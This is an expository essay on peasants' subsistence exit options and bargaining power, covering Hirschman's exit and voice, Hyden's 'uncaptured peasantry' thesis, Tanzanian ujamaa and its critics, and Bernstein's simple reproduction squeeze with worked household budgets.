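# Subsistence Exit Options and the Bargaining Power of Peasants

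## Peasants, subsistence and the choice between exit and voice

A subsistence exit option is a rural household's ability to stop dealing with a government, buyer or employer and live off its own land. Social scientists disagree about how much power this ability gives. Göran Hyden, a Swedish political scientist, argued in 1980 that African peasants had so much of it that neither states nor markets had managed to "capture" them. James Scott, an American political scientist, later made a related argument about people in Southeast Asia who moved into the hills to stay out of reach of lowland states. Critics doubt that many rural households were ever so independent. They also doubt that being able to live without a government is enough to get anything from it. Much of the disagreement stems from different definitions of "peasant", "subsistence" and "exit".

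### Who counts as a peasant

A peasant is a small farmer who works mainly with family labour, eats part of the harvest and sells part of it. In his influential *Peasants*, the anthropologist Eric Wolf (1966) contrasted the peasant with the American farmer, who buys land, labour and equipment in order to sell at a profit. The peasant runs a household and has to feed everyone in it, whether or not the year was profitable. Wolf also contrasted the peasant with what anthropologists of his time called the "primitive" cultivator. Nearly all such cultivators trade, marry or fight with their neighbours, but the peasant also has to give a regular share of what he produces to somebody with power over him. Wolf therefore argued that cultivators become peasants once they are subject to a state, in which power-holders from outside their own stratum can make demands on them and punish refusal.

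Wolf set this out as a kind of budget. A household must eat, which he put at roughly 2,000 to 3,000 calories per person per day. It must also set aside seed and fodder and replace worn-out tools, pots and clothes (the "replacement fund"), and provide for weddings and festivals (the "ceremonial fund"). Peasants also owe a "fund of rent", by which Wolf meant any charge that a superior power can levy on their work on the land, whether in labour, produce or money.

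His example is a forty-acre farm in Mecklenburg, north-eastern Germany, in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries. It yielded 10,200 pounds of grain, of which 3,400 went to seed and 2,800 to feed four horses. The lord took 2,700 of the remaining 4,000 pounds. That left the family 1,300 pounds, or about 1,600 calories a day each. This was too little to live on, so they had to get the rest of their food from their garden and animals. The Kuikuru of the Amazon, by contrast, met their needs for food and replacement with three and a half hours of work a day, then stopped because they had no social or technical reason to continue.

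A peasant, by Wolf's definition, is already subject to a ruler, so Hyden's phrase "uncaptured peasant" is close to a contradiction. The phrase makes sense only if capture is a matter of degree, so that a household can owe tax and still refuse most other demands.

### Were African cultivators peasants?

For a long time most anthropologists working in Africa did not use the word "peasant". They studied "tribesmen", whom they treated as a separate category. Mafeje (1985), in *Peasants in Sub-Saharan Africa*, traced how this changed. In 1953 Robert Redfield, an American who had worked in Mexico and had never been to Africa, suggested that the growth of markets in West Africa implied a peasantry to supply them. British anthropologists mostly ignored him. In 1961 Lloyd Fallers, who had done his fieldwork in Buganda, in what is now Uganda, asked in the title of an article whether African cultivators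 should be called peasants. He looked above all for markets and for subordination to a higher political authority, and he found both. He had trouble finding a "great tradition", the learned high culture of which peasants elsewhere were supposed to have a village version.

By the 1970s the argument had moved from culture to economics. John Saul and Roger Woods held in 1971 that African peasantries were mainly a product of the meeting between international capitalism and older local economies. In classical European theory, however, a peasant owns a plot, whereas most African cultivators held land as members of a community and did not own it. Ken Post concluded in 1972 that in Africa the right to use land mattered more than the right to own it. He thought there was a contradiction between common ownership and private cultivation. Mafeje disagreed, arguing that families who went on working a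 plot could in practice keep it for good. He knew of no evidence that communities evicted such families, except that rulers took land from people they considered disloyal.

That exception matters for any argument about exit because a household's ability to withdraw from a ruler depends on its land. If the ruler can take land from a disloyal subject, the household is least secure when it most needs to withdraw.

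Mafeje's answer to the question of what to call rural Africans was that many were peasants and workers at once. Men went to the towns for wages while their families kept up the plot at home. The same man might be a cultivator in one season and a labourer in the next, using his wages to maintain a farm that helped support him. The land gives such a family real security, but it may also let an employer pay less, since he does not have to cover the whole cost of the family's food.

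Writers on rural Africa tended to treat common land rights, avoidance of markets and a retreat into subsistence as survivals from before capitalism. In *Some Conventional Orthodoxies in the Study of Agrarian Change*, the American political scientist Robert Bates thought that these traits were arguably products of the encounter with capitalism, and that many of them resulted from states' efforts to control rural people. If he is right, a village that grows its own food and avoids traders is weak evidence of life outside the state, because its people may have turned to subsistence in response to something the state did.

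### Growing food and living without trade

Subsistence production means growing or making things for the household's own use. Self-sufficiency is a much stronger condition, in which a household or group of households can sustain itself for years without outside trade or aid. People often confuse the two, and a hypothetical household illustrates the difference.

Suppose that a family harvests twenty sacks of maize in an ordinary year. It eats fourteen, keeps one for seed and sells five. The money from two of those sacks pays a cash tax, two more buy salt and cloth, and the last buys hoes. The family is not self-sufficient, even though three-quarters of the crop stays on the farm and most observers would call this a subsistence household. If it stops selling maize, it will eat as well as before for the rest of the year, but it will still owe the tax, the salt will soon run out and the clothes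 will wear thin. After some seasons the hoes will wear out too, and the harvest will start to shrink.

If the price of maize halves, the tax takes four of the five sacks the family sells, and the fifth buys only a sixth of the salt, cloth and hoes that the family used to buy. To buy as much as before, it would have to sell ten sacks and eat nine instead of fourteen. So a family that grows all its own food can still suffer badly from a price set far away. Wolf made the general point that where people trade only locally, sellers have to adjust their prices to what their neighbours can pay, but that prices in a distant market don't adjust in this way, and cultivators may have to produce far more just to replace what wears out.

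Peasants under this kind of pressure can produce more or consume less. Wolf relied on the Russian economist A. V. Chayanov to explain how far they will go to produce more. A peasant family does not count its own labour as a money cost. As long as its needs are unmet, it will work for returns at which a capitalist farm would make a loss, and it will even rent land at a price that makes no commercial sense rather than leave some of its members idle. This makes the peasant household very hard to drive out of business, but it may still bargain poorly, because a buyer who sees that families respond to a lower price by working harder has little reason to raise it.

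The invented household can hold out against a trader for a season or two, and perhaps longer if a local smith makes hoes. It can hold out against the tax collector only if he cannot find the family or does not dare to press it for payment. The word "subsistence" does not specify which outside parties a household can do without, or for how long.

### Exit and voice

The terms exit and voice come from the economist Albert Hirschman. His book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is about what people do when a firm or organisation they belong to, or do business with, gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain in the hope of improving matters, which he called voice. Loyalty is an attachment that makes people readier to speak up before they leave. Hirschman (1978), in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, explained that he had been arguing against both economists, who thought so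 highly of competition, which works through exit, that they disregarded voice, and political scientists, who studied protest and participation but neglected the people who left.

Hirschman at first assumed that exit was generally easy, except where loyalty held people back, and that voice took time and effort. He qualified this view in a later article, also called *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, after watching the wave of American protest that followed the invasion of Cambodia and the shootings at Kent State University. For peasants, exit can in any case be harder than voice, since leaving a village may mean clearing new land and going hungry until the first harvest.

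Applying the scheme to governments as well as firms creates a further difficulty. Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, point out that Hirschman thought of the deterioration as an accident that managers would want to correct if they knew about it. Customers who leave a failing shop alert its owner to a problem, but a government that doubles a tax does so on purpose and already knows that taxpayers will be angry. Their departure can change its mind only if it loses something when they leave.

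In 1978 Hirschman applied the scheme to politics, beginning with societies that had no state. He quoted Rousseau, who imagined that two "savages" would exchange a few blows over a meal, after which the loser would look for food elsewhere. Anthropologists had described similar departures in central Brazil. Among the Nambikuara, families who found their chief too demanding left and joined another band. Among the Kayapó, the losers of a formal duel had to leave the village, and sometimes a whole faction left together. Hirschman thought that such regular exit prevented large centralised societies from forming. It also left voice undeveloped, since people who can easily walk away from a dispute have little need for a political process to settle it.

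Hirschman thought the effect on the group left behind depends on why people leave. When they leave because they lost a quarrel, those who stay are probably pleased, a reaction he called "good riddance". When they leave because another band has a better chief, their own chief has some reason to improve. The studies he had read contained little evidence on this. He added that these societies, however well they handled disputes, had been no match for the centralised ones that arose elsewhere.

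Empty land does not guarantee freedom. The Dutch ethnologist H. J. Nieboer and later the economist Evsey Domar argued that where land is plentiful, lords have a motive to introduce slavery or serfdom, because free labourers could otherwise leave and farm for themselves. Hirschman accepted that the same open land could lead to a society without rulers or to a highly coercive one, depending on other conditions.

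Wealth that can move is harder for a government to seize. Montesquieu believed that the bill of exchange, a paper claim to money that a merchant could send abroad, had forced princes to govern more wisely because they could no longer find and seize merchants' fortunes. Adam Smith observed that the owner of capital can take it to another country, while land "cannot be removed" and its extent is never a secret. Peasants usually lack the protection of mobile wealth because their exit option depends on a field, which the government can locate, measure and sometimes take away.

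This leaves peasants two ways out. They can move, as Scott's hill peoples did, and give up their old fields. Or they can stay and withhold their crops or labour, which is closer to what Hyden had in mind. Hirschman, when he wrote about stateless societies, considered only people who physically moved away. Clark and colleagues use a broader definition, under which exit is any change of behaviour by which a citizen accepts a loss but denies the government her loyalty, including working less. By that definition, a family that replaces the cotton it grew for a state marketing board with maize has exited without leaving home.

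### Escape, a floor and leverage

An exit option may give a household three things, which writers on peasants do not always distinguish. The household may escape a demand, as when it stops growing cotton and no longer owes the levy on it. It may gain a floor, a standard of living below which bad terms cannot push it, because it would do better to refuse them and eat its own maize. And it may gain leverage, when the other party improves its terms or changes its conduct for fear that the household will withdraw.

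Any of these can be present without the others. Refugees who flee a tax into barren hills have escaped it but have almost no subsistence floor. The maize-growing family has some floor but still pays the tax. The Kayapó who left after losing a duel escaped and could support themselves, but nothing suggests that the village they left behaved differently afterwards.

European emigration shows that the effect of exit depends on how rulers view it. In the nineteenth century, governments let millions of people leave for America. Hirschman thought that many rulers were glad to see them go because the emigrants included a good number of socialists and anarchists. He cited a study of Italy before the First World War which found that the socialist vote was lower where emigration was higher. He also suspected that emigration made it safer for governments to give the vote to those who remained. If so,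 emigration brought political change because it eased the pressure on governments, rather than because they feared losing more people.

In the 1950s, two governments came to fear emigration. Ireland was losing about 15 people per thousand each year between 1956 and 1961, mostly to Britain, and its politicians responded in 1958 with a national economic plan meant to give people reasons to stay. Hirschman left open whether the plan or Britain's later economic troubles did more to slow the outflow. East Germany, which was losing people to West Germany at the same time, built the Berlin Wall in 1961.

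Clark and colleagues discuss East Germany in 1989, when the opening of the Hungarian border gave East Germans a way out again. People who had kept quiet for decades began to protest in Leipzig and East Berlin, and the government gave way. In their reading, the government had always needed its citizens to keep the economy running, and could ignore them only while they were unable to leave. They conclude that a believable threat to exit is necessary for influence but not sufficient, since the government must also depend on the people who make the threat. A single case interpreted after the fact to illustrate a model cannot establish this rule, and other events in Eastern Europe that year may also have contributed to the outcome. Still, the government's dependence on its citizens explains why Ireland tried to keep would-be emigrants in the 1950s, when earlier governments had been happy to let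 them leave.

Much of the dispute over peasants is about whether being able to escape or live off their own land gives them bargaining power. Few scholars deny that a family's own land can keep it alive in bad times, or that people have sometimes escaped a tax or a labour draft. It is harder to show that rulers and buyers had to treat peasants better as a result. That requires evidence of what rulers and buyers needed from the countryside, whether they could get it elsewhere, and whether they could use force to stop peasants from withdrawing.

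The same question arises about artificial intelligence. Suppose AI systems did nearly all the work in an economy and made most of its business decisions, while some people kept farms and workshops that ran without AI. Those people might be able to live without the AI-run economy, but could they influence what it did if it no longer needed their work, goods or spending?

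## Hyden's claim that African peasants were uncaptured

Göran Hyden argued that peasants could ignore much of what their governments asked of them, and that this did more than anything else to hold back Tanzania's economy. He made the case in *Beyond Ujamaa in Tanzania* (1980), written after the Tanzanian government had spent more than a decade trying to bring farmers into socialist villages. He extended the argument to Africa as a whole in *No Shortcuts to Progress* (1983).

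### Why officials could not compel peasants

Hyden's argument rests on peasants' access to land. He wrote that an African peasant owns his land or at least has an undisputed right to till it, and can therefore escape official demands much more easily than a tenant under feudalism or a worker under capitalism. The Ugandan political scientist Mahmood Mamdani quotes this passage in *A Great Leap Backward*, a hostile review of the second book.

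A household with land could also support itself. Hyden borrowed the Marxist term "mode of production", meaning how a society organises work and who controls the land, the tools and the product. He thought Africa had a separate peasant mode of production, which continued alongside capitalism in some countries and socialism in others. The political scientist Kathleen Staudt, in her review *Beyond Ujamaa in Tanzania*, describes the households he had in mind as short of labour rather than land, reliant on growing their own food, and with limited involvement in cash crops.

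The third premise was that such households had insurance. Hyden called the networks of support among kin, neighbours and fellow believers the "economy of affection". If a harvest failed, relatives would help, so the family did not have to turn to an employer or the government. In *The Economy of Affection*, Hyden (2005) later reduced the logic of these networks to three principles: whom you know matters more than what you know, sharing your wealth is more rewarding than investing it in economic growth, and helping someone today brings a return later. The word "affection" is a little misleading, since much of this support is reciprocity between people who expect to need each other.

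In Hyden's view, an official therefore lacks the hold over a peasant that a landlord or employer would have. Suppose an official wants three men each to grow an acre of cotton. One rents his field from a landlord who can evict him, and another works on an estate whose manager can dismiss him. Both will probably grow the cotton. The third farms land that his family cleared. The official can lecture him, offer him a price or send a policeman, but the man does not depend on the official for food. He may plant the cotton late, weed it badly and put his effort into maize.

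Hyden put this as small is powerful. He was mainly describing the power to refuse, and his argument would hold even if officials never offered peasants better terms.

In the second book, Hyden argued that once the colonial rulers had left, the economy of affection came to dominate public life, and peasant society absorbed the state instead of being captured by it. In his account, politicians were spokesmen for groups of kin and clients, rather than landlords or capitalists, and these groups expected a share of what the office brought in. Leaders preferred bureaucracy to markets because it gave them jobs to hand out, and officials bent rules to benefit kin and clients. Reforms that moved decisions closer to the villages only made it easier for local networks to control those decisions.

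Hyden wrote that where no working market existed, force was the most likely tool for dealing with the uncaptured peasant, and that some leaders had given up democratic principles "often against their will". Nieboer and Domar had reasoned similarly about lords and open land.

### Why Hyden wanted peasants captured

Hyden regarded peasant independence as an obstacle to development, whereas most writers who admire it want to protect it. A government needs revenue and crops to pay for industry and services, and it cannot plan on farmers who may stop delivering. The economy of affection also made capital hard to build up, because relatives had a claim on the proceeds when a farmer or shopkeeper did well. Hyden therefore saw the main problem facing African rulers as how to capture many small producers for national economic purposes.

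Hyden was less clear about the means. In the 1980 book he doubted that higher prices, political education or administrative reform could influence peasants much from outside. Staudt notes that he left it vague whether, if other means failed, the state should acquire enough power to use force and take control of land. This ambiguity matters because he explained the peasants' freedom mainly by their control over land.

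By 1983 Hyden had put his hopes in the market and foreign aid. He argued that African countries could not skip capitalism, and that they had more to learn from the early history of industrial societies than from contemporary India, China or the Soviet Union. In his view, they lacked a strong capitalist class. He wanted aid donors to stop channelling most of their money through governments and to support private groups and markets directly, so that such a class could grow.

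Mamdani objected that a local capitalist class had already begun to form in most African countries, mainly since independence. This class depended on government posts and contracts at home and on foreign firms abroad. He thought Hyden was blaming a pre-capitalist past for the features of this capitalism that Hyden disliked, such as monopoly and bureaucracy. Mamdani, a Marxist who wanted a democratic revolution led by workers and made largely by peasants, considered Hyden's programme a step back towards colonial rule. Hyden's remedy is problematic even if one rejects Mamdani's politics, because peasants would give up much of their ability to refuse in return for growth whose benefits they had no assurance of sharing.

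### Ujamaa from persuasion to force

Hyden drew his main evidence from Tanzania. More than 90 percent of its people lived in the countryside, and its first president, Julius Nyerere, wanted to build socialism there. He called his policy *ujamaa*, a Swahili word usually translated as "familyhood".

Nyerere believed that he was restoring part of traditional African society, which he described in writings that Spalding (1996) collected in *The Tanzanian peasant and Ujamaa*. In his account, everybody worked, and nobody went hungry while others had more than they needed. Land belonged to the community, and individuals had only the right to use it. Nyerere conceded that this had been "an equality of poverty", with cooperation only on small things. He wanted to keep the old attitudes and add modern tools and larger farms.

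The Arusha Declaration of 1967 committed Tanzania to socialism and self-reliance, with farming as the foundation. The country would feed itself, and export crops such as cotton, coffee and tea would earn money for farmers and the state. In the same year the government began to promote ujamaa villages. Families who lived in scattered homesteads would move together, work a common field and share what it produced, while keeping plots of their own. Villages would also be easier to supply with schools, clinics and clean water. Nyerere at first insisted that people should join voluntarily.

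Too few peasants moved into villages voluntarily, so in 1973 the Tanzanian government made living in a village compulsory, with a deadline of the end of 1976. Over those three years officials, helped by soldiers and party militia, moved several million people. In some places they burned or pulled down houses so the owners could not go back. The campaign now aimed mainly to resettle people, and communal farming became secondary.

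The government moved most rural people into villages, where officials could find and count them, but it did not get the collective agriculture it had created the villages for. Families tended their own plots first and gave the communal field whatever time was left, often very little. By 1980 even sympathetic observers generally accepted that the policy had failed to build a socialist society in the countryside.

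Hyden saw the neglected fields as evidence that the peasantry was uncaptured. Spalding argues instead that the fields were neglected because Nyerere had misread the tradition he was trying to revive. She consulted ethnographies of three Tanzanian peoples to see how they had owned land and shared labour.

The Ndendeuli of southern Tanzania lived in communities of perhaps 150 to 200 people and cooperated a good deal. A man who needed to clear a field called on neighbours he counted as kin, and each decided whether to come based on what he already owed and whom he hoped to call on later. The man who had claimed the field owned it and everything it produced. People settled quarrels at meetings, which usually ended with beer, but nobody could enforce the decisions. On this evidence, the Ndendeuli already knew how to work together and would have had good reason to dislike a communal field, because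 a day's work there did not oblige any particular neighbour to help in return.

Spalding found similar independence among the Makonde, on the southern coastal plateau, whose village leaders had almost no power to punish. A newcomer had the same rights as other residents after two years, and anyone who disliked the local arrangements could move on. Citing Hyden, she remarks that sanctions do little when people have an attractive way out. The Shambala of the north-eastern mountains, by contrast, had chiefs who collected taxes and commanded labour, and their lineages held land permanently. A Shambala man could still leave and found a new lineage elsewhere, but he had more to lose by going than a Makonde man did.

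This supports the part of Hyden's argument about weak rulers and open land, but counts against the idea of a single African peasantry with shared values. Spalding chose the three peoples unsystematically, as she admits, and the studies describe past customs. She also allows that erratic and often coercive government may have done as much as any clash of cultures to make ujamaa fail. People whom soldiers have just moved from their homes may neglect a communal field whatever their traditions.

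*Deconstructing Ujamaa* (2020) argues that behind Nyerere's socialist language, ujamaa assumed, as other development programmes did, that rural Africans were helpless victims whom others had to raise to a Western standard of living. Hyden credited peasants with far more power, but he too treated their preferences mainly as a difficulty for planners. Staudt asked why peasants should not be left to change their own way of farming when they saw a reason to.

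### Does affection explain what peasants did?

Hyden's critics accepted that kinship mattered in rural Africa, but they doubted that it explained why peasants farmed as they did or that kinship networks protected all their members.

Mamdani's evidence came from his study of a village in Lango, northern Uganda. Poorer families there owned about as much land as better-off ones, 4.26 acres on average against 4.2, but they cultivated only 1.92 acres, while the better-off families cultivated 3. This was partly because they lacked adequate tools. A poor household had on average 2.59 people able to work but only 1.74 hoes, some so worn that they did half the job. Although these families had the secure access to land that Hyden's argument requires, they left more than half of it idle and still depended on employers for wages.

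The same study describes how shared labour changed. Before colonial rule, teams called *Wang Tic* worked in turn on each family's plot, and the family gave them millet beer or food in thanks. Colonial officials then ordered the villagers to clear large blocks of land some distance away, where each family had to cultivate an acre of cotton and food using *Wang Tic* labour. As differences in wealth grew, some families could no longer afford the beer, so they kept working in other people's fields but could not call the team to their own. The custom still looked communal, but it now moved labour from poor households to richer ones and to the colonial state.

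During the droughts of the late 1960s, so many families ran short of millet that the system broke down. Villagers replaced it with a voluntary team, the *Awak*, in which every member worked and had a turn to use the team's labour, with no beer required. But members still needed cash. One after another, starting with the most desperate, they used their turns to hire the team out to a capitalist employer and kept the payment. They were selling labour on the market through an institution that Hyden would have counted as insurance against it.

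One Ugandan village cannot represent all of rural Africa, and Tanzania may have had less inequality. But the history of the *Wang Tic* shows why a list of mutual-help customs is poor evidence of independence. Whether a work party protects a household from outside demands depends on who has the means to call it and where the product goes.

Staudt objected that Hyden assumed the peasant was a man. Women grew most of the subsistence food in Africa and spent more time than men in the fields, and they often ran the farm when men left to find work. She quotes an old Zambian farmer who compared a woman's position to that of a slave. The family sells a hundred bags of maize, and the husband gives his wife 20 kwacha (about 25 dollars at the time). The next year the family sells three hundred bags, and he gives her 20 kwacha again.

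Hyden claimed that peasants responded weakly to prices, and he took this as a sign that ties of family and community counted for more than economic calculation. But if a husband collects the money at the cooperative, a higher price gives no incentive to the wife who would have to do the extra weeding. She may have a good economic reason to refuse the extra work, but the statistics will show only that the household did not respond. Staudt added that peasants generally faced poor terms of trade, which could by itself explain why they produced little for sale. Hyden would need to show that output stayed low even when the people doing the work received a good return, which a single figure for household output cannot establish.

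Staudt also applied Hyden's thesis to women. If capture comes through wages, cash crops and party politics, women were less captured than men, since men entered all of these first. Women were therefore the peasants most independent of the state, but they depended on their husbands, who controlled the land. Spalding's ethnographies contain similar cases. No woman headed a household among the Ndendeuli, because she would have needed a man's labour and his voice in the community. The Makonde could pawn relatives, mostly female, as security for a debt, and they kept domestic slaves. The freedom to clear new land and start again belonged largely to male heads of households.

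Employers could benefit from this arrangement too. Hyden had claimed that Tanzania's peasants blocked attempts to make subsistence cheaper for capital. Staudt pointed out that a migrant labourer's wife does make it cheaper through her unpaid work, because she feeds herself and the children from the plot.

Mamdani also disagreed with Hyden's view that national politicians were serving their clans. He saw factions of a new business class using ethnic loyalty to gather followers. They made their money through the state, and anyone who lost a key government position was likely to lose his fortune. That would explain, without any appeal to pre-capitalist values, why elections and coups were so bitter. The two accounts are compatible up to a point, since a politician can owe favours to his kin and also need office to stay rich. But they differ on the remedy. If the rich depend on the state, capturing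 more peasants will give them more to fight over and may not produce the independent capitalists Hyden hoped for.

### Taxes, compulsory crops and removal

The objection from political coercion is simpler. African peasants had been paying taxes and growing crops under orders for decades, so it is hard to see how they were uncaptured.

According to Mamdani, peasants owed an annual tax and a growing range of "contributions" in money or labour for roads, wells, schools, churches or the ruling party. A family might avoid any one of these, but to escape them all it would have to cross the border as refugees, and it would then be subject to another state. Peasants also depended on buying tools and other necessities, and this dependence became a separate subject of dispute.

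Mamdani thought Hyden had missed all this because he was looking for landlords. In *Peasants and Democracy in Africa*, Mamdani credited him with starting from the way peasants produced. But the main rural question in Asia and Latin America had been who owned the land, and Hyden concluded from the absence of landlords in Africa that nobody had power over the peasant. Mamdani argued in a 1985 talk that in Uganda it was the colonial state that had reshaped the rural economy.

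Hyden wrote in *No Shortcuts to Progress* that colonial rulers had tried hard to change how Africans produced and to make them accept the rules of capitalism, but had generally failed to complete the change. On this view, taxes and forced cotton growing were real impositions but left the peasant household intact. Mamdani replied that capitalism spreads in stages and can use older arrangements for a long time without replacing them, as it did with the work parties of Lango.

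The two men were partly arguing about what counts as capture. A tax is a fixed demand, and once a family has sold enough maize to pay it, the collector has no say in how they spend the rest of the year. An order to plant an acre of cotton goes further, but an inspector can check whether it has been planted. Making someone farm well is much harder, because that depends on hundreds of small decisions about when to plant and how carefully to weed, and no government could station an official in every field. Peasants could therefore be fully subject to taxes and planting orders and still defeat attempts to make them farm well.

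The forced villages fit this description closely. The Tanzanian government could see where people lived, and it succeeded in moving them into the villages. But it could not watch everyone who worked on the communal plots, and it failed to establish communal farming. The peasants had kept an exit option, in the broad sense that Clark and colleagues give the word "exit".

But the removals seriously weaken Hyden's first premise, because peasants' right to till the land is hardly undisputed if the government can order them to leave. Mafeje had noted that rulers sometimes took land from people they thought disloyal, but here a government uprooted whole districts regardless of loyalty. The peoples Spalding described had been able to move away from a bad chief because land was open and chiefs were weak. Now the state decided who moved. Hyden could fairly reply that resettled families got new plots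 and went on feeding themselves, but he would then have to give up the claim that their land was secure and rely entirely on the family's control over its own work.

Hyden's claim is also hard to disprove. He could count peasants as uncaptured if they ignored an order, but the government's use of force would also fit his theory, since he expected it of rulers who had no other hold on peasants. To distinguish his view from Mamdani's, one would have to measure how much extra labour and produce the force brought in, and whether those gains continued after the soldiers left.

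### Hyden's replies and a qualified defence

The argument continued through 1986 and 1987, largely in the journal *Development and Change*. Hyden (1986) answered his critics there in *The Anomaly of the African Peasantry*, and he published a rejoinder the following year. The title reflects the position he had held from the start, that Africa's peasants were an exception to what scholars had learned about peasants elsewhere. Mamdani agreed that Africa had a history of its own but thought Hyden had left most of it out.

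By 2005 Hyden was describing the economy of affection more broadly, as a feature of African politics in general, in which personal relations hold society together and people bend formal rules to suit informal ones. None of its three principles mentions land or farming, and he said that such institutions also exist elsewhere but are more prominent in Africa. This version is easier to defend because it can apply to a minister or a city trader as well as to a farmer. But it gives less support to the original thesis, because someone may find a job through a cousin and share his pay with relatives while depending completely on that job.

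Waters (1992), who had worked with refugees in western Tanzania, gave the most sympathetic of the early assessments in *A Cultural Analysis of the Economy of Affection and the Uncaptured Peasantry*, which treated Hyden's idea as a question about culture. He reported that people running field projects had learned by trial and error to manage through personal ties, and that few of them had heard of Hyden. This is modest support for the idea from practitioners with no stake in the academic dispute, but it is better evidence of how to get things done in a village than of why Tanzania was poor.

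Waters was unsure how long the economy of affection would last. East Africa's cities were so new that nobody could tell whether children born in them would keep up networks rooted in village life, or whether these would fade once fewer people arrived from the countryside. He did agree with Hyden that Tanzanian villagers can fall back on subsistence if the roads, schools and water systems fail, while people in an industrial country no longer can.

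## Whether African peasants were self-sufficient

Villagers who can live off their fields when the roads fail may still be unable to keep that up for years. This matters for Hyden's thesis because a government can wait out a family that will need salt and a new hoe within a season or two. Kasfir (1986) reviewed both of Hyden's books at length in *Are African peasants self-sufficient?* Hyden published his article on the "anomaly" of the African peasantry in the same journal later that year.

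The exchange continued into October 1987 with Cliffe's *The Debate on African Peasantries* (1987) and Williams's *Primitive Accumulation* (1987). Primitive accumulation is Marx's phrase for the process that separates small producers from their land and tools, so they have to work for others. Williams's subtitle, "The Way to Progress?", echoed the title of Hyden's second book. Hyden wanted rulers to capture peasants because he thought peasants could live without the market. If peasants already depended on it, capture would take away their freedom for the sake of a dependence that already existed.

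Hyden allowed that African peasants grew some crops for sale, so evidence that they traded does not refute him. His critics need to show that peasants could not have stopped trading, or could have stopped only by making sacrifices that few would accept.

### Trade before and under colonial rule

Bates found that Africa did not fit what he called the model of the natural economy, though he thought that if the model held anywhere it ought to hold there. Many scholars had started from this model, in which villagers produce for their own use, hold land in common and stay out of the market until it reaches them and destroys their way of life. Quoting the anthropologist Jack Goody, Bates described trade routes that ran from Madagascar up the East African coast to the Red Sea, the Persian Gulf and India long before Europeans arrived. In West Africa, merchants brought salt, cloth and beads south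 from the Sahara and took gold, ivory and slaves north. People there used cowrie shells from the Maldives as money.

Bates's colonial cases are better evidence about ordinary households than the gold and ivory trade because African farmers and traders took the initiative themselves. Trade in gold and ivory can enrich a king without affecting most farms. Ghana became the world's leading producer of cocoa within a generation. In northern Nigeria, local businessmen organised the export of groundnuts on a large scale. African farmers in the Rhodesias, now Zambia and Zimbabwe, bought wagons, maize mills, pumps and ox-drawn ploughs, and put up fences for better cattle.

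Tanzania had a smaller export trade. *Capitalists, Peasants and Land in Africa* (Williams 1991) reports that most smallholders there concentrated on food crops under colonial rule. But in the 1950s and 1960s they expanded their export crops, especially cotton, coffee and cashew nuts. This is a problem for Hyden's argument, which drew its main evidence from the years after 1967. If kinship ties made Tanzanian farmers indifferent to the market, they should have been at least as indifferent in the 1950s, when those ties were presumably no weaker.

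The farmers may still have been able to stop. A cocoa grower who also planted yams could leave the pods on the trees and go on eating. He would lose the return on years of work and have to do without whatever he bought with the cocoa money. How well he could bear that would depend on what he was buying.

### What a household had to buy

At independence most rural Tanzanians grew most of their own food, built their own houses and collected their own fuel, according to Awaaz Magazine's *The Evolution of Rural Policies in Tanzania*. Yet they were not independent. German officials had forced some of them to grow cotton, and both the Germans and the British demanded taxes in money so that people would have to sell something. The colonial authorities also encouraged Asian and Arab traders to carry consumer goods into the most remote areas. By independence, officials had realised that in many places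 people would grow crops for money because they wanted goods and schooling.

According to Mamdani, a peasant household had to buy at least a hoe, a knife, a machete and an axe, as well as salt, soap, matches, paraffin, clothing, utensils and medicine. Without these, he wrote, "survival is literally impossible".

This is too strong as a statement about survival. People lived in northern Uganda before anyone sold them matches or paraffin, and a family can go without soap indefinitely. But going back to older ways takes skills and suppliers that may have disappeared. If factory-made hoes have put the village smith out of business, a family that stops buying them cannot turn to him when its last one breaks. Some goods are also needed more urgently than others. A sick child may need medicine this week, while a worn hoe reduces next year's harvest.

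Mamdani's distinction between control over the labour process and control over the wider conditions of production fits these facts better than his remark about survival. He accepted that peasants had some control over how and when they worked, but they did not control the wider conditions because they had to replace their tools through a market whose prices others set. Compulsory labour for the state limited even their control over the work. Merchants or state agencies then took much of the surplus through the terms on which they bought crops and sold goods, which they could do even where there was no landlord.

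A group of Marxist writers turned this into a general theory. *The commoditization debate* sets out their view that peasant farms are tied to the capitalist economy but won't necessarily disappear under it, and that researchers have to examine how buying and selling keep such farms going in their present form. On this view, Hyden is wrong to start from a separate peasant mode of production with its own logic. Bernstein (2003) discusses a related habit, "peasant essentialism", which treats household subsistence and village solidarity as the defining qualities of peasants. That description does not fit well when a household grows its own maize but has to buy the hoes.

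### The simple reproduction squeeze

Henry Bernstein, a British sociologist who had worked in Tanzania, gave the best-known account of how dependence on bought goods puts growing pressure on households. In 1977 he called this the "simple reproduction squeeze". Simple reproduction means that a household replaces what it uses up but does not grow richer. The squeeze comes when costs rise or the family earns less for its work, so that it has to work more to maintain the same standard of living.

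In an invented example, a family has three acres of food crops and one acre of cotton. The cotton acre yields 300 kilograms, which the family sells at 10 shillings a kilogram. Then the price of cotton drops to 8 shillings and the price of everything the family buys rises by a fifth, while the tax stays the same.

| Yearly expense | Cost before (shillings) | Cotton needed before (kg) | Cost after (shillings) | Cotton needed after (kg) |
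|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 600 | 60 | 600 | 75 |
| Tools | 600 | 60 | 720 | 90 |
| Cloth, salt, soap, paraffin | 1,200 | 120 | 1,440 | 180 |
| School and medicine | 600 | 60 | 720 | 90 |
| Total | 3,000 | 300 | 3,480 | 435 |

The family must now sell 45 percent more cotton to live as it did before. At the old yield, that takes 1.45 acres. If the family takes the extra land from its food crops, it loses 15 percent of its food land and may have to buy grain, which means selling still more cotton. If it clears new ground, someone has to do the clearing and weeding. If continuous planting wears out the soil and the yield falls to 250 kilograms an acre, the family needs 1.74 acres.

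The family could also refuse to grow more and accept a poorer life. One acre of cotton now brings in 2,400 shillings, and 1,320 of that goes to tax and tools. The remaining 1,080 shillings pays for half of the household goods, schooling and medicine the family used to buy.

This second course is a kind of withdrawal, and the budget shows roughly how far it can go. If the family buys nothing except tools, it must still sell enough cotton to pay for them and the tax, which took 120 kilograms before prices changed and takes 165 kilograms afterwards. The family can refuse to grow any cotton above that minimum. So a fall in the crop price gives the family less reason to sell but increases the amount it has to sell.

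Hyden's account is strongest for the part above the minimum, and his critics' account for the part below it, so much depends on where one sets the minimum. A family may consider schooling a necessity even though no one would starve without it, and the minimum rises as people come to expect more. Williams notes that taxes in colonial Tanganyika (now mainland Tanzania) were high relative to cash earnings, which would also have raised the minimum.

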